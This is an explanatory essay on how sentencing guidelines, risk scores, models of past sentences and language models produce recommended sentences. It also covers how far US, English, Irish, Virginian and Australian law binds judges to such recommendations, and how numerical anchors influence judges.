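# Judicial discretion and algorithmic sentencing recommendations: freedom to depart and the duty to give reasons

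## What a recommended sentence is and how it is produced

Before sentencing a convicted person, a judge often sees a range of months from an official table, a score between one and ten, or a prison term proposed by a computer model. A recommended sentence is a sentence, or a range of sentences, that a table, formula or model proposes to the judge for a particular case. The judge still pronounces the sentence, and how firmly the law binds the judge to the recommendation varies by country and by tool. Lawyers and researchers disagree about how free the judge should be to depart from it, or choose another outcome, and about what explanation the judge owes for departing from it or following it.

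Some writers would hand the whole task of sentencing to computers. *Sentencing by Computer* (2018), a law review article, argues that computers could set sentences more effectively and fairly than judges do. It grants that judges' nuanced knowledge may be hard to program and that some risk-predicting algorithms may entrench discrimination against minority groups, but concludes that designers can overcome these problems. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, largely disagrees. He argues that the meeting of one judge with one defendant has a moral value of its own, which a machine's intrusion can diminish, and that software should help judges use their discretion without taking it from them. This disagreement is hard to settle in general because the machines compute quite different things.

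### Discretion and the aims of sentencing

Sentencing discretion is the judge's legal freedom to choose among the sentences that the law allows for an offence. Judges need some discretion because a sentence has several purposes. It should punish offenders in proportion to the wrong they did (desert, or retribution), discourage them and others from crime (deterrence), and help them live lawfully afterwards (rehabilitation). It should also protect the public, chiefly by keeping dangerous people locked up (incapacitation). Donohue remarks that these purposes only occasionally favour the same sentence. An elderly accountant who empties a charity's account may deserve a substantial prison term but pose hardly any further danger, while a young addict who keeps shoplifting is likely to reoffend, though each offence is minor.

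Legislatures seldom say which aim of sentencing should take priority. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Mohd Nizam, 2021) points out that New Zealand's Sentencing Act 2002 lists purposes and principles of sentencing but gives no particular weight to any of them. Two judges can therefore agree on every fact in a case and still differ over the sentence.

Marvin Frankel became a federal trial judge in New York in November 1965 and had to pass his first sentence within a week or two. Frankel (1986) recalled that nothing he had learned in law school bore directly on sentencing and that almost none of his colleagues were better prepared. A convicted bank robber could get anything from 0 to 25 years, and in his experience the sentence depended more on the judge than on the case. In his 1973 book, *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*, he called such broad power lawless and proposed a commission to write binding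 rules. *Marvin Frankel's Mistakes and the Need to Rethink Federal Sentencing* (Adelman and Deitrich, 2008) reports that he wanted "a detailed chart or calculus" with numerical grading wherever possible, and that he thought computers would help the commission think in an orderly way. He still wanted personal circumstances to affect the sentence, but the guidelines would fix roughly how much.

Adelman, himself a federal judge, and Deitrich are unimpressed by Frankel's evidence. Frankel cited no data on actual sentences. The nearest he came to a real case was an anecdote about a "Judge X", who had decided on a four-year sentence but imposed five years after the defendant, speaking from notes, verbally abused the court.

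### The guideline table

The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 turned Frankel's proposal into federal law. It created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, which writes the guidelines for federal courts. The guidelines are built around a grid, the Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), with 43 offence levels as rows and six criminal history categories as columns. Each cell gives a guideline range, from 0–6 months to life. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), due to take effect on November 1, 2026, move the table within the manual without changing its figures.

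A recommended sentence is a range of months, calculated by addition and subtraction from a description of the crime and the person's record. For example, a person with no record might plead guilty to robbery, and the court might set the offence level at 20.

This example starts with the defendant's criminal record. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025) assigns three points for each earlier prison sentence of more than a year and a month, two for each shorter one of at least sixty days, and one for each lesser sentence, up to a total of four points for lesser sentences. This defendant has no points and so falls in Category I, which covers zero or one point. In the sentencing table, the range at row 20, column I is 33–41 months.

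The guilty plea then lowers the offence level. Under the rule in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Acceptance of Responsibility* (2005), a defendant who clearly accepts responsibility for the offence gets a two-level reduction. If the level was 16 or higher before this reduction, it drops by one more level when the government files a motion stating that early notice of the plea spared it from preparing for trial. Here, the full reduction lowers the level from 20 to 17 and the range from 33–41 months to 24–30. Without the government's motion, the level would be 18 and the range 27–33 months. The guidelines provide only for prison in this part of the table, so the plea shortens the prison term but does not replace it with another kind of sentence.

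Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 821*, some people with no criminal history points get two further levels off. For a non-violent offence at level 17, that would mean level 15 and a range of 18–24 months. The reduction would affect many other cases but not this one, because it excludes anyone who used violence or credible threats, as a robber nearly always has.

Calculating the range is mechanical once the levels are known, but setting the levels can require judgment. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) starts involuntary manslaughter at level 12 if the conduct was criminally negligent, at 18 if it was reckless, and at 22 if it was reckless driving. For a person in Category I, before any other adjustment, those levels give ranges of 10–16 months, 27–33 months and 41–51 months. The range therefore depends on whether somebody decides that the defendant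 was criminally negligent or reckless, a question on which sensible people differ and which no table answers. Similarly, the robbery guideline adds two levels if the robber "physically restrained" someone, and federal appeal courts disagreed about what those words meant until the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) rewrote the provision. In the example above, before the plea is taken into account, those two levels would raise the range from 33–41 months to 41–51.

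The discount for pleading guilty also depends on judgment, some of it the prosecutor's. A defendant may ask the court to exclude evidence, lose, and only then plead guilty. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that resolving such a request can take preparation, briefing and argument, so how much work the plea saved is open to dispute. Most defendants get the discount. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted 1,229 robbery cases in fiscal 2025, and the court took off the full three levels in about 92 percent of them. For the few defendants who don't get the discount, it works more like a penalty. In the worked example, the bottom of the range is 37.5 percent higher without the discount than with it, while Judge X's outburst added 25 percent. Adelman and Deitrich make much the same comparison, and it is fair, because Frankel offered the anecdote as an example of arbitrary power, and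 the system he inspired attaches a larger penalty to a defendant's failure to accept responsibility.

Donohue describes the guidelines as algorithms written by committees instead of programmers, and their drafting history supports this description. One early draft was meant to list every harm an offence could cause, and it required users to find the fourth root of the property damage on a calculator. Other commissioners thought it unworkable. The version the Commission adopted relied more on data about past sentences, which it adjusted for policy reasons. Each cell in the table is therefore a compromise between what judges used to do and what the Commission and Congress thought they should have done. Congress also wanted narrow ranges. For terms of the length in the example, the top of the range may exceed the bottom by no more than a quarter, so a range that starts at 24 can go no higher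 than 30.

Adelman and Deitrich object to the whole method. They argue that there is no fixed list of the facts that may properly bear on a moral judgment, and that any numerical scheme will put crimes and people that differ in important ways into the same cell. This is true of every grid, but whether it is a reason to do without one depends on how much worse the alternative is. Both Frankel and his critics had little data on that.

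### Risk scores and the step from prediction to recommendation

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. It is typically based on a few facts already on file, such as age, the current charge and earlier convictions, though some tools add an interview about work, family and friends. The tool weights each item, adds up the results and produces a number or a band such as "low" or "high".

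In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and found that most risk tools in use are built on classical statistics and not on machine learning, in which a computer finds its own rules by searching for patterns in data. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American tool for decisions about release before trial, scores nine factors. Its developers seem to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard way of measuring how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome, and then rounded them to whole numbers so that staff could add them up easily. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which probation services in many countries use, came out of clinical psychology and criminology. The only working example of advanced machine learning that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify was at Pennsylvania's parole board.

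COMPAS, a commercial product and the best-known tool, is harder to classify. Donohue describes it as machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that its maker publishes little about how it works, and that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. The reconstruction is better evidence than Donohue's description, although an outsider cannot be certain. Either way, the judge receives three bar charts, each showing a score from one to ten.

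These tools predict moderately well. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values of 0.64 to 0.73 in a survey of six pretrial tools, and 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies of tools used at sentencing.

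Even a perfect forecast becomes a recommendation only once somebody decides at what level of risk prison should begin. If a well-calibrated tool gives a person a 30 percent risk of reoffending, about thirty of every hundred people with that score will reoffend, but that figure alone doesn't determine whether any of them should go to prison.

That decision depends on how bad each possible mistake is. Let *p* be the risk, *H* the harm of the new crime that prison would prevent, and *C* the harm of imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. If public protection were the only aim, prison would be the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). Someone who thinks the two harms are equally bad gets a threshold of 50 percent and would keep the person with a 30 percent risk out of prison, while someone who accepts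 the same forecast but thinks the new crime is four times as bad gets a threshold of 20 percent and would imprison that person. Data on reoffending cannot determine the ratio between *C* and *H*, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise call the choice of threshold a normative matter. A label such as "high risk" already contains such a choice, usually made by the tool's designers long before the hearing.

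A risk score becomes a recommendation only when a rule ties it to an action. Kentucky's bail law, for example, made release the default for defendants in the lower bands of a point score. At sentencing there is often no such rule. According to Donohue, COMPAS and similar tools were meant for bail and parole decisions, and a Wisconsin pre-sentence report that he quotes warned the judge that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether the offender should go to prison. Yet since Virginia began the practice in 1994, many American states have allowed or required judges to consider such scores at sentencing. A judge who has a score but no rule for acting on it has to choose a threshold, and does so without stating it.

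Donohue's main worry about these scores is that they bear only on incapacitation. Youth, for example, raises the predicted risk because young people reoffend more. Many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency, because the young are less to blame, but the score does not take this into account.

A risk-based system can also take account of the other aims of sentencing. In the 1970s researchers designed a system for the US federal parole authorities that combined a prediction of reoffending with the seriousness of the crime, and gave every factor a weight in advance. *The computer*, a critical account of the scheme, describes it as a tempting attempt to combine the best of two rival theories of punishment. The resulting system is very like a guideline table, with risk along one side and seriousness along the other, and somebody still has to choose the figures in the cells.

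### Models of what other judges did

Another kind of model predicts the judge's sentence rather than the offender's future behaviour. Its makers collect past cases and record the aggravating and mitigating facts and the sentence in each. A computer then finds the pattern that best connects the facts with the sentences. Court staff enter the facts of a new case, and the model outputs the sentence that earlier judges would probably have imposed. The prediction is a number of months, so it already looks like a recommendation. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak introduced a tool of this type in 2020, at first for a single drug offence.

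Mohd Nizam proposed a similar model for New Zealand in a law dissertation, describing it as a way to organise past decisions so that a judge can see how colleagues reacted to similar facts. On this account, the model does not reproduce moral reasoning, and the sentence it proposes is not binding. Mohd Nizam argues for it mainly on grounds of efficiency and doubts that greater consistency, the benefit most people would name first, is a good reason to adopt it.

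The way these models work gives grounds for that doubt. Suppose half the judges in a country give 12 months for an offence and the other half give 24, because the first group cares most about rehabilitation and the second about deterrence. A model that minimises its average squared error will propose 18 months, a sentence that no judge imposed and neither theory of punishment supports. If past judges were harsher on one group of defendants, and the recorded facts give any clue to who belongs to it, the model will also recommend harsher sentences for that group. An unusual fact that nobody recorded, such as a defendant's having turned himself in to protect a friend, cannot affect the recommendation. The recommendation reflects what judges have done, so anyone who treats it as what this judge ought to do is assuming that the earlier sentences were about right.

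The US guidelines implicitly rest on the same premise, because the Commission also started from past sentences. But the Commission, a public body, reviewed the old averages and deliberately changed some of them, and its reasons are on record for anyone to challenge.

### A language model asked for a sentence

A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can recommend a sentence from a written description of the case, without a table or a collection of coded cases. The user types in or uploads the description, or perhaps the whole file, and asks for a sentence. The model produces its answer one fragment of text at a time, computing which continuation is likely given everything before it. It learned those likelihoods from an enormous body of writing, and further training then shaped its answers towards what people rated as good ones. The answer is in prose and typically gives a term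 of imprisonment or a range, with a paragraph of reasons.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that machine learning brings its largest gains with rich material such as text, sound and video, whereas risk tools work from a short list of facts. A language model removes this limitation because it can process documents that the older tools' forms have no field for, such as the victim's statement, the psychiatrist's report and the letter from the defendant's employer.

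The drawback of using a language model is that nobody can say what quantity its recommended number represents. A COMPAS score estimates reoffending, and a model of past sentences estimates what judges did. A language model's training text includes statutes, judgments, newspaper columns and crime fiction, and there is no list of factors and weights for a defence lawyer to dispute. The aim that the sentence serves may depend on how the user phrased the request. Many systems also pick their words partly at random, so the same file can produce different terms on different runs. The reasons the model gives may not describe how it arrived at the figure, because it generates both as plausible text.

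Any model that proposes a sentence outright is also hard to check because no later event shows whether the sentence was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to study risk tools partly because their predictions can eventually be compared with whether the person came to court or was arrested again. One can compare a recommended sentence of 24 months with what other judges gave, what a guideline range would have been, or someone's considered opinion of what the offender deserved, but these comparisons may lead to three different conclusions about the same recommendation.

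## How far the law binds a judge to a recommendation

In the worked example, a robber who pleaded guilty faced a guideline range of 24 to 30 months. Whether the judge may impose 18 months, or 40, depends on the legal force of the table. Lawyers distinguish three grades of force. A judge must follow a mandatory recommendation, must follow a presumptive one unless the case meets a stated test, and must consider an advisory one but may reject it. These labels are rough, since nearly every system has exceptions. What a judge must find before choosing another sentence, and what a higher court does afterwards, are more informative than the label.

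| System | Legal force | When the judge may choose another sentence | What a higher court does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidelines, 1987–2005 | Mandatory, with limited exceptions | The case has a feature that the Commission did not adequately consider | Reverses a departure that falls outside the exceptions |
| England and Wales | Presumptive | Following the guideline would be contrary to the interests of justice | Asks whether the sentence is wrong in principle, manifestly excessive or, in some cases, unduly lenient |
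| US federal guidelines since 2005 | Advisory | The aims of sentencing set by statute support a different sentence | Reviews the sentence for reasonableness and defers to the trial judge |
| Virginia | Voluntary | No test | Cannot review the judge's rejection of the guideline |

### The US federal guidelines as binding rules

From November 1987, when the federal guidelines took effect, a judge had to sentence within the range unless the case had an aggravating or mitigating feature that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered. This exception was narrow because a judge could not rely on features the Commission had already adequately considered. In an ordinary case, a judge had no grounds to depart, and an appeal court would reverse a judge who left the range. *Booker Rules*, a law review article on the provisions that bound judges in this way, argues that the system was badly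 out of balance and that its framers had never intended this.

The system fell because it conflicted with the right to trial by jury. Under the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, a defendant can insist that a jury find every element of the crime, and the prosecution must prove each one beyond reasonable doubt. At sentencing, however, judges find further facts themselves and need only think them more likely true than not. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the judge imposed twelve years for a firearm offence with a ten-year maximum, after finding that the crime had a racial motive. The Supreme Court set the sentence aside, holding that a jury must find any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises the penalty above the statutory maximum.

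*Blakely v. Washington* (2004) extended the rule to a state's guidelines. The statute allowed up to ten years for the offence, but the state's sentencing rules set a standard range of 49–53 months. The judge gave 90 months after finding deliberate cruelty. The Court treated the top of the standard range as the true maximum, since the judge could not lawfully exceed it on the facts Blakely had admitted.

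In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to the federal table. A jury had convicted Booker on evidence that he had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine in a duffel bag, and the range based on that verdict was 210–262 months. The judge then found that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice, which raised the range to 360 months to life. The judge imposed 360 months, 98 more than the guidelines allowed on the jury's verdict.

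The drug statute permitted a life sentence. If the guidelines had been only advice, the judge could have found the same facts and imposed the same 30 years without infringing the right to a jury. The Court wrote that everyone agreed on this point. The constitutional violation arose because the judge found the facts and then had to follow the guidelines' sentencing table. The Court also rejected the government's argument that the rule in *Blakely* should not apply to guidelines written by a commission instead of Congress, since the defendant faces the same extra years in prison whoever wrote the rule.

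The Court could have cured the fault either by keeping the table binding and requiring juries to find the drug quantities and similar facts, or by making the table advisory and letting judges go on finding them. One majority of five justices held that the system violated the Sixth Amendment, and another majority of five chose the advisory remedy. Only Justice Ginsburg belonged to both. Justice Breyer, writing for the second majority, reasoned that Congress wanted sentences to reflect what offenders had really done. Judges learn much of this from probation officers' reports, which are often unavailable until after the trial. He also expected jury findings to make sentencing much more complex and reward skilful plea bargaining.

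The Court therefore struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory and another that governed appeals. This remedy is an odd match for Booker's complaint, because he had objected that a judge rather than a jury decided how much crack he possessed, and a judge could still decide that after he won.

### What advice means on appeal

After *Booker*, appeal courts had to review sentences for reasonableness, a standard vague enough to let mandatory guidelines return in practice. If appeal courts approved every sentence within the guideline range and overturned most of the others, trial judges would soon learn to stay within the range. In his petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, Victor Rita asked whether one appeal court had in this way preserved "de facto mandatory Guidelines", which bind judges in practice although the law lets judges reject them.

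Rita's range was 33–41 months, the same as the robber's before any discount for pleading guilty. Rita asked for less because of his poor health, his military service and the danger he would probably face in prison, but the judge gave him 33 months. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an appeal court may presume a sentence within the range to be reasonable. It reasoned that the judge and the Commission have both concluded that a sentence of this length is right for such a case, and that their agreement makes the sentence more likely to be reasonable. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more the judge relied on the table to choose the sentence.

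Appeal courts may adopt the presumption but need not, and trial judges cannot use it at all. In *Nelson v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a sentencing judge cannot start by presuming that the guideline sentence should apply.

The Supreme Court considered a sentence outside the range in *Gall v. United States* (2007). Brian Gall had joined a conspiracy to sell ecstasy as a student, but he left it voluntarily and rebuilt his life before he was charged. The guidelines recommended 30–37 months in prison, but the judge gave him probation. The appeal court reversed, saying that so large a difference needed extraordinary circumstances, and the Supreme Court then reversed the appeal court. The Federal Judicial Center's *An Outline of Selected Appellate Cases After Gall and Kimbrough* explains that an appeal court may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable,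 but may not presume that one outside it is unreasonable. The appeal court may still consider the size of the difference, but, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2007) pointed out in a note on the case, it cannot reverse merely because it could reasonably have preferred another sentence.

In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may reject the crack cocaine guideline as bad policy, even in an ordinary case. Under the guidelines of the time, a crack dealer faced the same sentence as someone who dealt in 100 times as much powder cocaine. Derrick Kimbrough's range was 228–270 months. With powder alone, it would have been 97–106. The trial judge thought the crack guideline disproportionate and unjust and imposed 180 months. The appeal court set this sentence aside because it held that disagreement with the ratio could never justify leaving the range, but the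 Supreme Court restored it.

Kimbrough's 180-month sentence was also the statutory minimum for his offences. The judge could reject the Commission's range but could not go below that minimum. Statutory minimum terms therefore remained binding after *Booker*.

*Kimbrough* left some doubt about how far a judge may disagree with guidelines other than the one for crack cocaine. The Court said that a decision to leave the range may deserve the most respect when the case is unlike those the Commission had in mind, and that closer review may be appropriate when the judge simply disagrees with a guideline in an ordinary case. It saw no need for closer review of disagreement with the crack guideline, because the Commission had taken the ratio from a 1986 statute without drawing on its own data and experience. Two years later, in *Spears v. United States*, the Court confirmed that a judge may leave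 the range solely because of disagreement with the crack ratio, even in an ordinary case.

Under these decisions, judges have considerable freedom to choose the sentence, but they must still calculate the range. A judge who calculates it wrongly commits an error that can send the case back, even if the final sentence lies outside the range. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Court held that a judge may not apply a newer guideline to an older crime if it raises the range, a rule that would make little sense if the advisory range had no effect on sentences.

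### The removal of departures in 2025

US federal law long used the word "departure" in a narrower sense than the ordinary one. After *Booker*, a judge first calculated the range, then considered the exceptions set out in the Guidelines Manual, and finally weighed the broader factors that Congress lists in the sentencing statute. Leaving the range at the second step was called a departure, and leaving it at the third was called a variance.

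The manual's exceptions could be very specific. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) includes one for a bank robber who only passed a note to a teller, after which the teller had a fatal heart attack. This can be first-degree murder because the death happened during a robbery, but the provision said a lower sentence might be warranted.

Judges increasingly ignored the second step. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025), the move to variances sped up after *Irizarry v. United States* (2008). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a judge need not warn the parties before varying on an unexpected ground, although the procedural rules required a warning before a departure. The Commission abolished the second step effective November 1, 2025. It deleted most departure provisions but kept, in another form,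 the reductions for defendants who help prosecutors and for those who plead guilty under a programme for resolving cases early.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1* (2025) instructs the judge to calculate the range correctly and then weigh factors such as the nature of the offence, the defendant's history, the aims of sentencing and the need to avoid unjustified disparity. The sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to meet those aims. Congress told the Commission that its recommendations on prison should generally leave out education, employment and family ties, but the judge can consider all of them when choosing the sentence.

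The Commission calls the change "outcome neutral". It intends judges to keep relying on the same facts, so the robber with the note can still ask for a lower sentence, now as a variance. In substance, the judge's freedom is as wide as before. But defence lawyers can no longer point to a provision in which the Commission itself supported leniency in such a case. They can cite only an appendix of deleted text. Defendants may also lose some warning, because a judge who raises a sentence on one of the deleted grounds is now varying and, under *Irizarry*, need not give notice.

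### England and Wales: a duty with an exception

English law places a firmer duty on the judge. Section 59 of the Sentencing Act 2020 requires every court to follow any relevant guideline unless it is satisfied that this would be contrary to the interests of justice. The old American rule also combined a duty with an exception, but to use the exception a judge had to show that the Commission had missed something. An English judge may accept that the guideline covers the facts and still find that the result would be unjust in this case. It is less clear that an English judge could reject a guideline as bad policy, as the judge in *Kimbrough* did, because section 59 does not mention policy disagreement.

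The duty also constrains a judge less when the range is wide. Under section 60 of the *Sentencing Act 2020*, following a guideline for a particular offence includes choosing a sentence within its offence range, which runs from the least serious form of the offence to the most serious. The guideline usually divides this range into categories with narrower ranges. The court must identify the category that best fits the case to find a starting point, but section 60 creates no separate duty to stay within that category's range.

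A judge who must stay within an offence range running from a community sentence to twelve years' custody still has far more choice than a US federal judge had before 2005 with a range of 24–30 months. The discretion a recommendation leaves therefore depends on how wide it is as well as on its legal force. Even a mild duty to follow software that proposes a single figure, such as 26 months, would restrict the judge more than the English duty does.

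In England, the Court of Appeal asks whether a sentence was wrong in principle or manifestly excessive, so a departure from the guideline does not in itself decide an appeal. For certain offences, the Attorney General can also ask the court to increase a sentence that was unduly lenient. A sentence would be open to challenge on either ground if the judge ignored a relevant guideline without good cause, but it should stand if the judge had a sound reason for departing from it.

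Irish law has the same exception but imposes a weaker duty. Under section 92 of the *Judicial Council Act 2019*, a court must "have regard to" a relevant guideline unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice, in which case it must state why. Read literally, a judge must justify not considering the guideline, but needs no justification for considering it and then choosing a different sentence. The rule is therefore closer to the American advisory system than to the English system, despite the shared exception.

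### Virginia: advice without an appeal

Virginia judges receive a recommended range in nearly every felony case and may disregard it. A judge who does so must file an explanation, but under the Code of Virginia, failure to follow any part of these rules is not reviewable on appeal. In *Brian David Luttrell v Commonwealth*, the Virginia Court of Appeals repeated its settled view that the ranges do not bind the trial judge.

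Virginia courts have read the bar on appeals broadly, so a defendant cannot challenge on appeal how the judge treated a particular factor when applying the guidelines. Federal and Virginia judges both work with advisory ranges, but an error that would entitle a federal defendant to a new sentencing hearing gives a Virginia defendant no remedy.

A Virginia judge may sentence above or below the guidelines' recommendation. If the guidelines recommend probation and the statute allows ten years, the judge can impose ten years, and the defendant cannot challenge the sentence for ignoring the recommendation. The state's appeal courts generally leave a sentence alone if it is within the statutory maximum. A 2023 bill would have allowed an appeal if the judge's explanation was missing or inadequate. The Virginia Public Access Project's *Discretionary sentencing guidelines; written explanation, appeal*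 (2023) lists the bill as killed.

Virginia shows that giving judges freedom is not the same as protecting defendants. A mandatory guideline protects defendants from unusually severe judges, but it also stops judges from adjusting the sentence when a case is unusual. Without any review, judges can make that adjustment, but defendants lose the protection from severe judges. Review for reasonableness is an attempt to provide some of both protections, though nobody can define the standard very exactly.

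### Australia's objection to arithmetic

In the systems described so far, the judge starts with a recommended figure or range, and the law determines how firmly it binds. In *Wong v The Queen* (2001), a majority of the High Court of Australia objected to the method that produces such figures. They rejected a table of suggested sentences for importing heroin, which a state appeal court had built mainly around the weight of the drug. In their view, a judge should weigh all the relevant facts together and arrive at one sentence. They thought that adding and subtracting time for each fact in turn risks mistakes, because the facts overlap and some may support a longer sentence while others support a shorter one.

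Suppose a judge starts at ten years, takes off 25 percent for a guilty plea and then takes another 10 percent off the result for remorse. The sentence is six years and nine months. If the guilty plea was the main evidence of remorse, the judge has rewarded the same fact twice, even though each step looks correct. If the judge instead adds the percentages and takes 35 percent off the starting figure, the sentence is six and a half years, which is three months shorter only because of the method of calculation.

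The High Court of Australia returned to the subject in *Markarian v The Queen* (2005). Markarian, who had worked as a driver for a heroin dealer, pleaded guilty and asked the judge to take four other offences into account. The prosecution appealed against his sentence, and the state appeal court worked out a new one in stages. The High Court unanimously set this aside because, according to its summary of the case, the factors were too many and their mix too complex for arithmetic (High Court of Australia, 2005). A majority preferred "instinctive synthesis", in which the judge weighs every competing factor and arrives at one final sentence without giving each a number.

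Justice Kirby of the High Court of Australia agreed that the appeal should succeed but objected to the method's name and to what it might excuse. He criticised the bare claim that a sentencer had acted on instinct. He favoured staged reasoning, as he had in *Wong*, because it is more open. If a judge writes that the offence deserved eight years and the guilty plea reduced this by two, the defendant can see the effect of the plea, and an appeal court can find the step that went wrong. If the judge says only that six years is right in all the circumstances, the appeal court may find nothing to correct unless the total is shocking. Justice Wakeling of the Alberta Court of Appeal has made a similar complaint, writing that a sentence is "not an intuitive response to unknown and unarticulated values".

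Staged reasoning makes the most sense where the law offers an incentive. Defendants deciding whether to plead guilty need to know roughly what they would gain, and they can learn this from a stated discount. Staged reasoning is less convincing for factors such as youth, addiction and remorse, because the importance of each depends on the others, and a separate number for each would look more exact than the judgment behind it. The majority in *Markarian* left some room for this distinction, accepting that arithmetic may sometimes make a sentence easier to understand, though not in a case as complicated as Markarian's.

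In New South Wales, the appeal court can issue guideline judgments, which sentencing judges must take into account, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Sentencing guidelines*. But the accepted order of reasoning in Australia is very different from that in US federal courts, where failing to calculate a range is an error. An Australian judge risks error by building a complicated sentence out of separate calculations. A computer model that gives each fact a weight and adds up the results follows the method the majority rejected. An Australian judge could perhaps use its output as a comparison with other cases, but would be unwise to start from that figure and adjust it.

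### Whether software should have less force than a guideline

The public can see how a federal sentencing guideline was made. In 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission published its proposed amendments in January and February, held public hearings in February and March, and sent the final text to Congress on April 30 with a reason for each change. Amendments take effect, usually on November 1, unless Congress decides otherwise. Congress has also told the Commission what to consider and requires the guidelines to be neutral as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status.

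The Commission also reviews its old rules in public. For 2026, it checked how often courts had applied each of 298 offence features that affect the sentencing range. It is deleting 26 that courts hardly ever used, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments in Brief* (2026) lists the guidelines affected.

A court service can buy a risk tool from a company, and a judge can open a chatbot, without any legislature having decided how the program should weigh one aim of sentencing against another. This is a good reason to give the program's recommendations less legal force than rules a legislature has approved. A rule that robbers should get 24–30 months settles how serious robbery is and how much liberty the public may take from a robber. Obliging judges to follow such a rule amounts to making law, which a vendor has no authority to do. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was similarly cautious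 in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which allowed judges to consider a COMPAS risk score but not to let it determine the sentence.

*Kimbrough* and *Rita* also support giving software less weight on appeal. An official body acting under statute issued the crack guideline, but the Supreme Court still let judges depart from it because they disagreed with it, since the Commission had not drawn on its own evidence and experience. A program with no official standing and no public record of how it produces its recommendations has an even weaker claim to deference. The presumption in *Rita* depends on the Commission and the judge both having considered what sentence serves the aims of the law. Predicting what past judges did involves no such consideration, so a judge's agreement with a model's prediction should earn no presumption on appeal.

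Official standing does not guarantee quality. The 100-to-1 ratio went through both Congress and the Commission, and a carefully tested private tool may well be more accurate than a clause that a committee accepted as a compromise. But accuracy is a reason to treat a tool's output as good evidence, not to give it legal force. A psychiatrist's report does not bind a judge, though the judge would be foolish to ignore a sound one. A risk score can deserve similar weight if its predictions prove accurate, but there is no later outcome against which to check a proposed sentence.

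A legislature could give a program the legal authority it lacks by adopting it by statute. The statute would need to specify one version and require the same public process for every update. Otherwise, a vendor that changed the weights would be changing the law without notice, hearings or a chance for the legislature to object. If the program were a language model that may give different answers to the same file, the rule could vary even if the version did not. In the United States, the right to a jury under *Booker* would apply no matter who wrote the binding rule, so a program still could not compel a judge to impose a longer sentence because of facts, other than earlier convictions, that no jury had found and the defendant had not admitted.

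Official adoption would also take away judges' freedom under the guidelines to reject a recommendation because they disagree with the policy behind it. The judge in *Kimbrough* could reject the crack guideline as bad policy because its 100-to-1 ratio was public. If a program's weights are secret, or if it has no fixed weights that a person could interpret, a judge may sense that its figure is too high but cannot identify the policy behind it and explain why that policy is wrong.

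## How advice comes to bind the individual judge

A US federal judge may reject a guideline range, and a Virginia judge may do so with no risk of reversal on appeal. Having this freedom does not mean that judges use it. Advice can bind judges in practice because rejecting it takes effort or carries risk, or because they hardly think of doing so. Researchers studying the causes have concentrated on how people estimate numbers and on who takes the blame when a decision goes wrong. Lack of time probably matters too, though the evidence for it is weaker.

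### The pull of a first number

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical judgment to move towards a number seen earlier, even when that number is irrelevant. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. The psychologists asked them whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for their best estimate. The estimates leaned towards whichever number had come up, even though it had plainly come from a wheel.

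Sentencing leaves plenty of room for anchoring because the facts of a case seldom point to one figure. When Englich and her colleagues gave experienced judges identical files, the outcomes ranged from acquittal to fifteen months in prison in a shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in a rape case.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether a plainly meaningless number could influence a sentence. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with instructions stating that the number was random and did not reflect any legal expertise. Each participant said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right,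 and then passed sentence as if they were the judge. Those shown the nine-month demand gave higher sentences than those shown the three-month demand.

Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so participants in the next experiment set the demand themselves by throwing dice. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine months again. Englich reports that 79 percent of these participants said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, but those with the higher demand still gave longer sentences. The participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom practice, so the dice result by itself is evidence only about beginners.

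Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, report a related experiment in which judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. Both demands came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The difference in sentences was roughly a third of the 22-month difference between the demands. According to Englich, experienced judges shifted as much as junior lawyers did and differed only in feeling more certain of the result.

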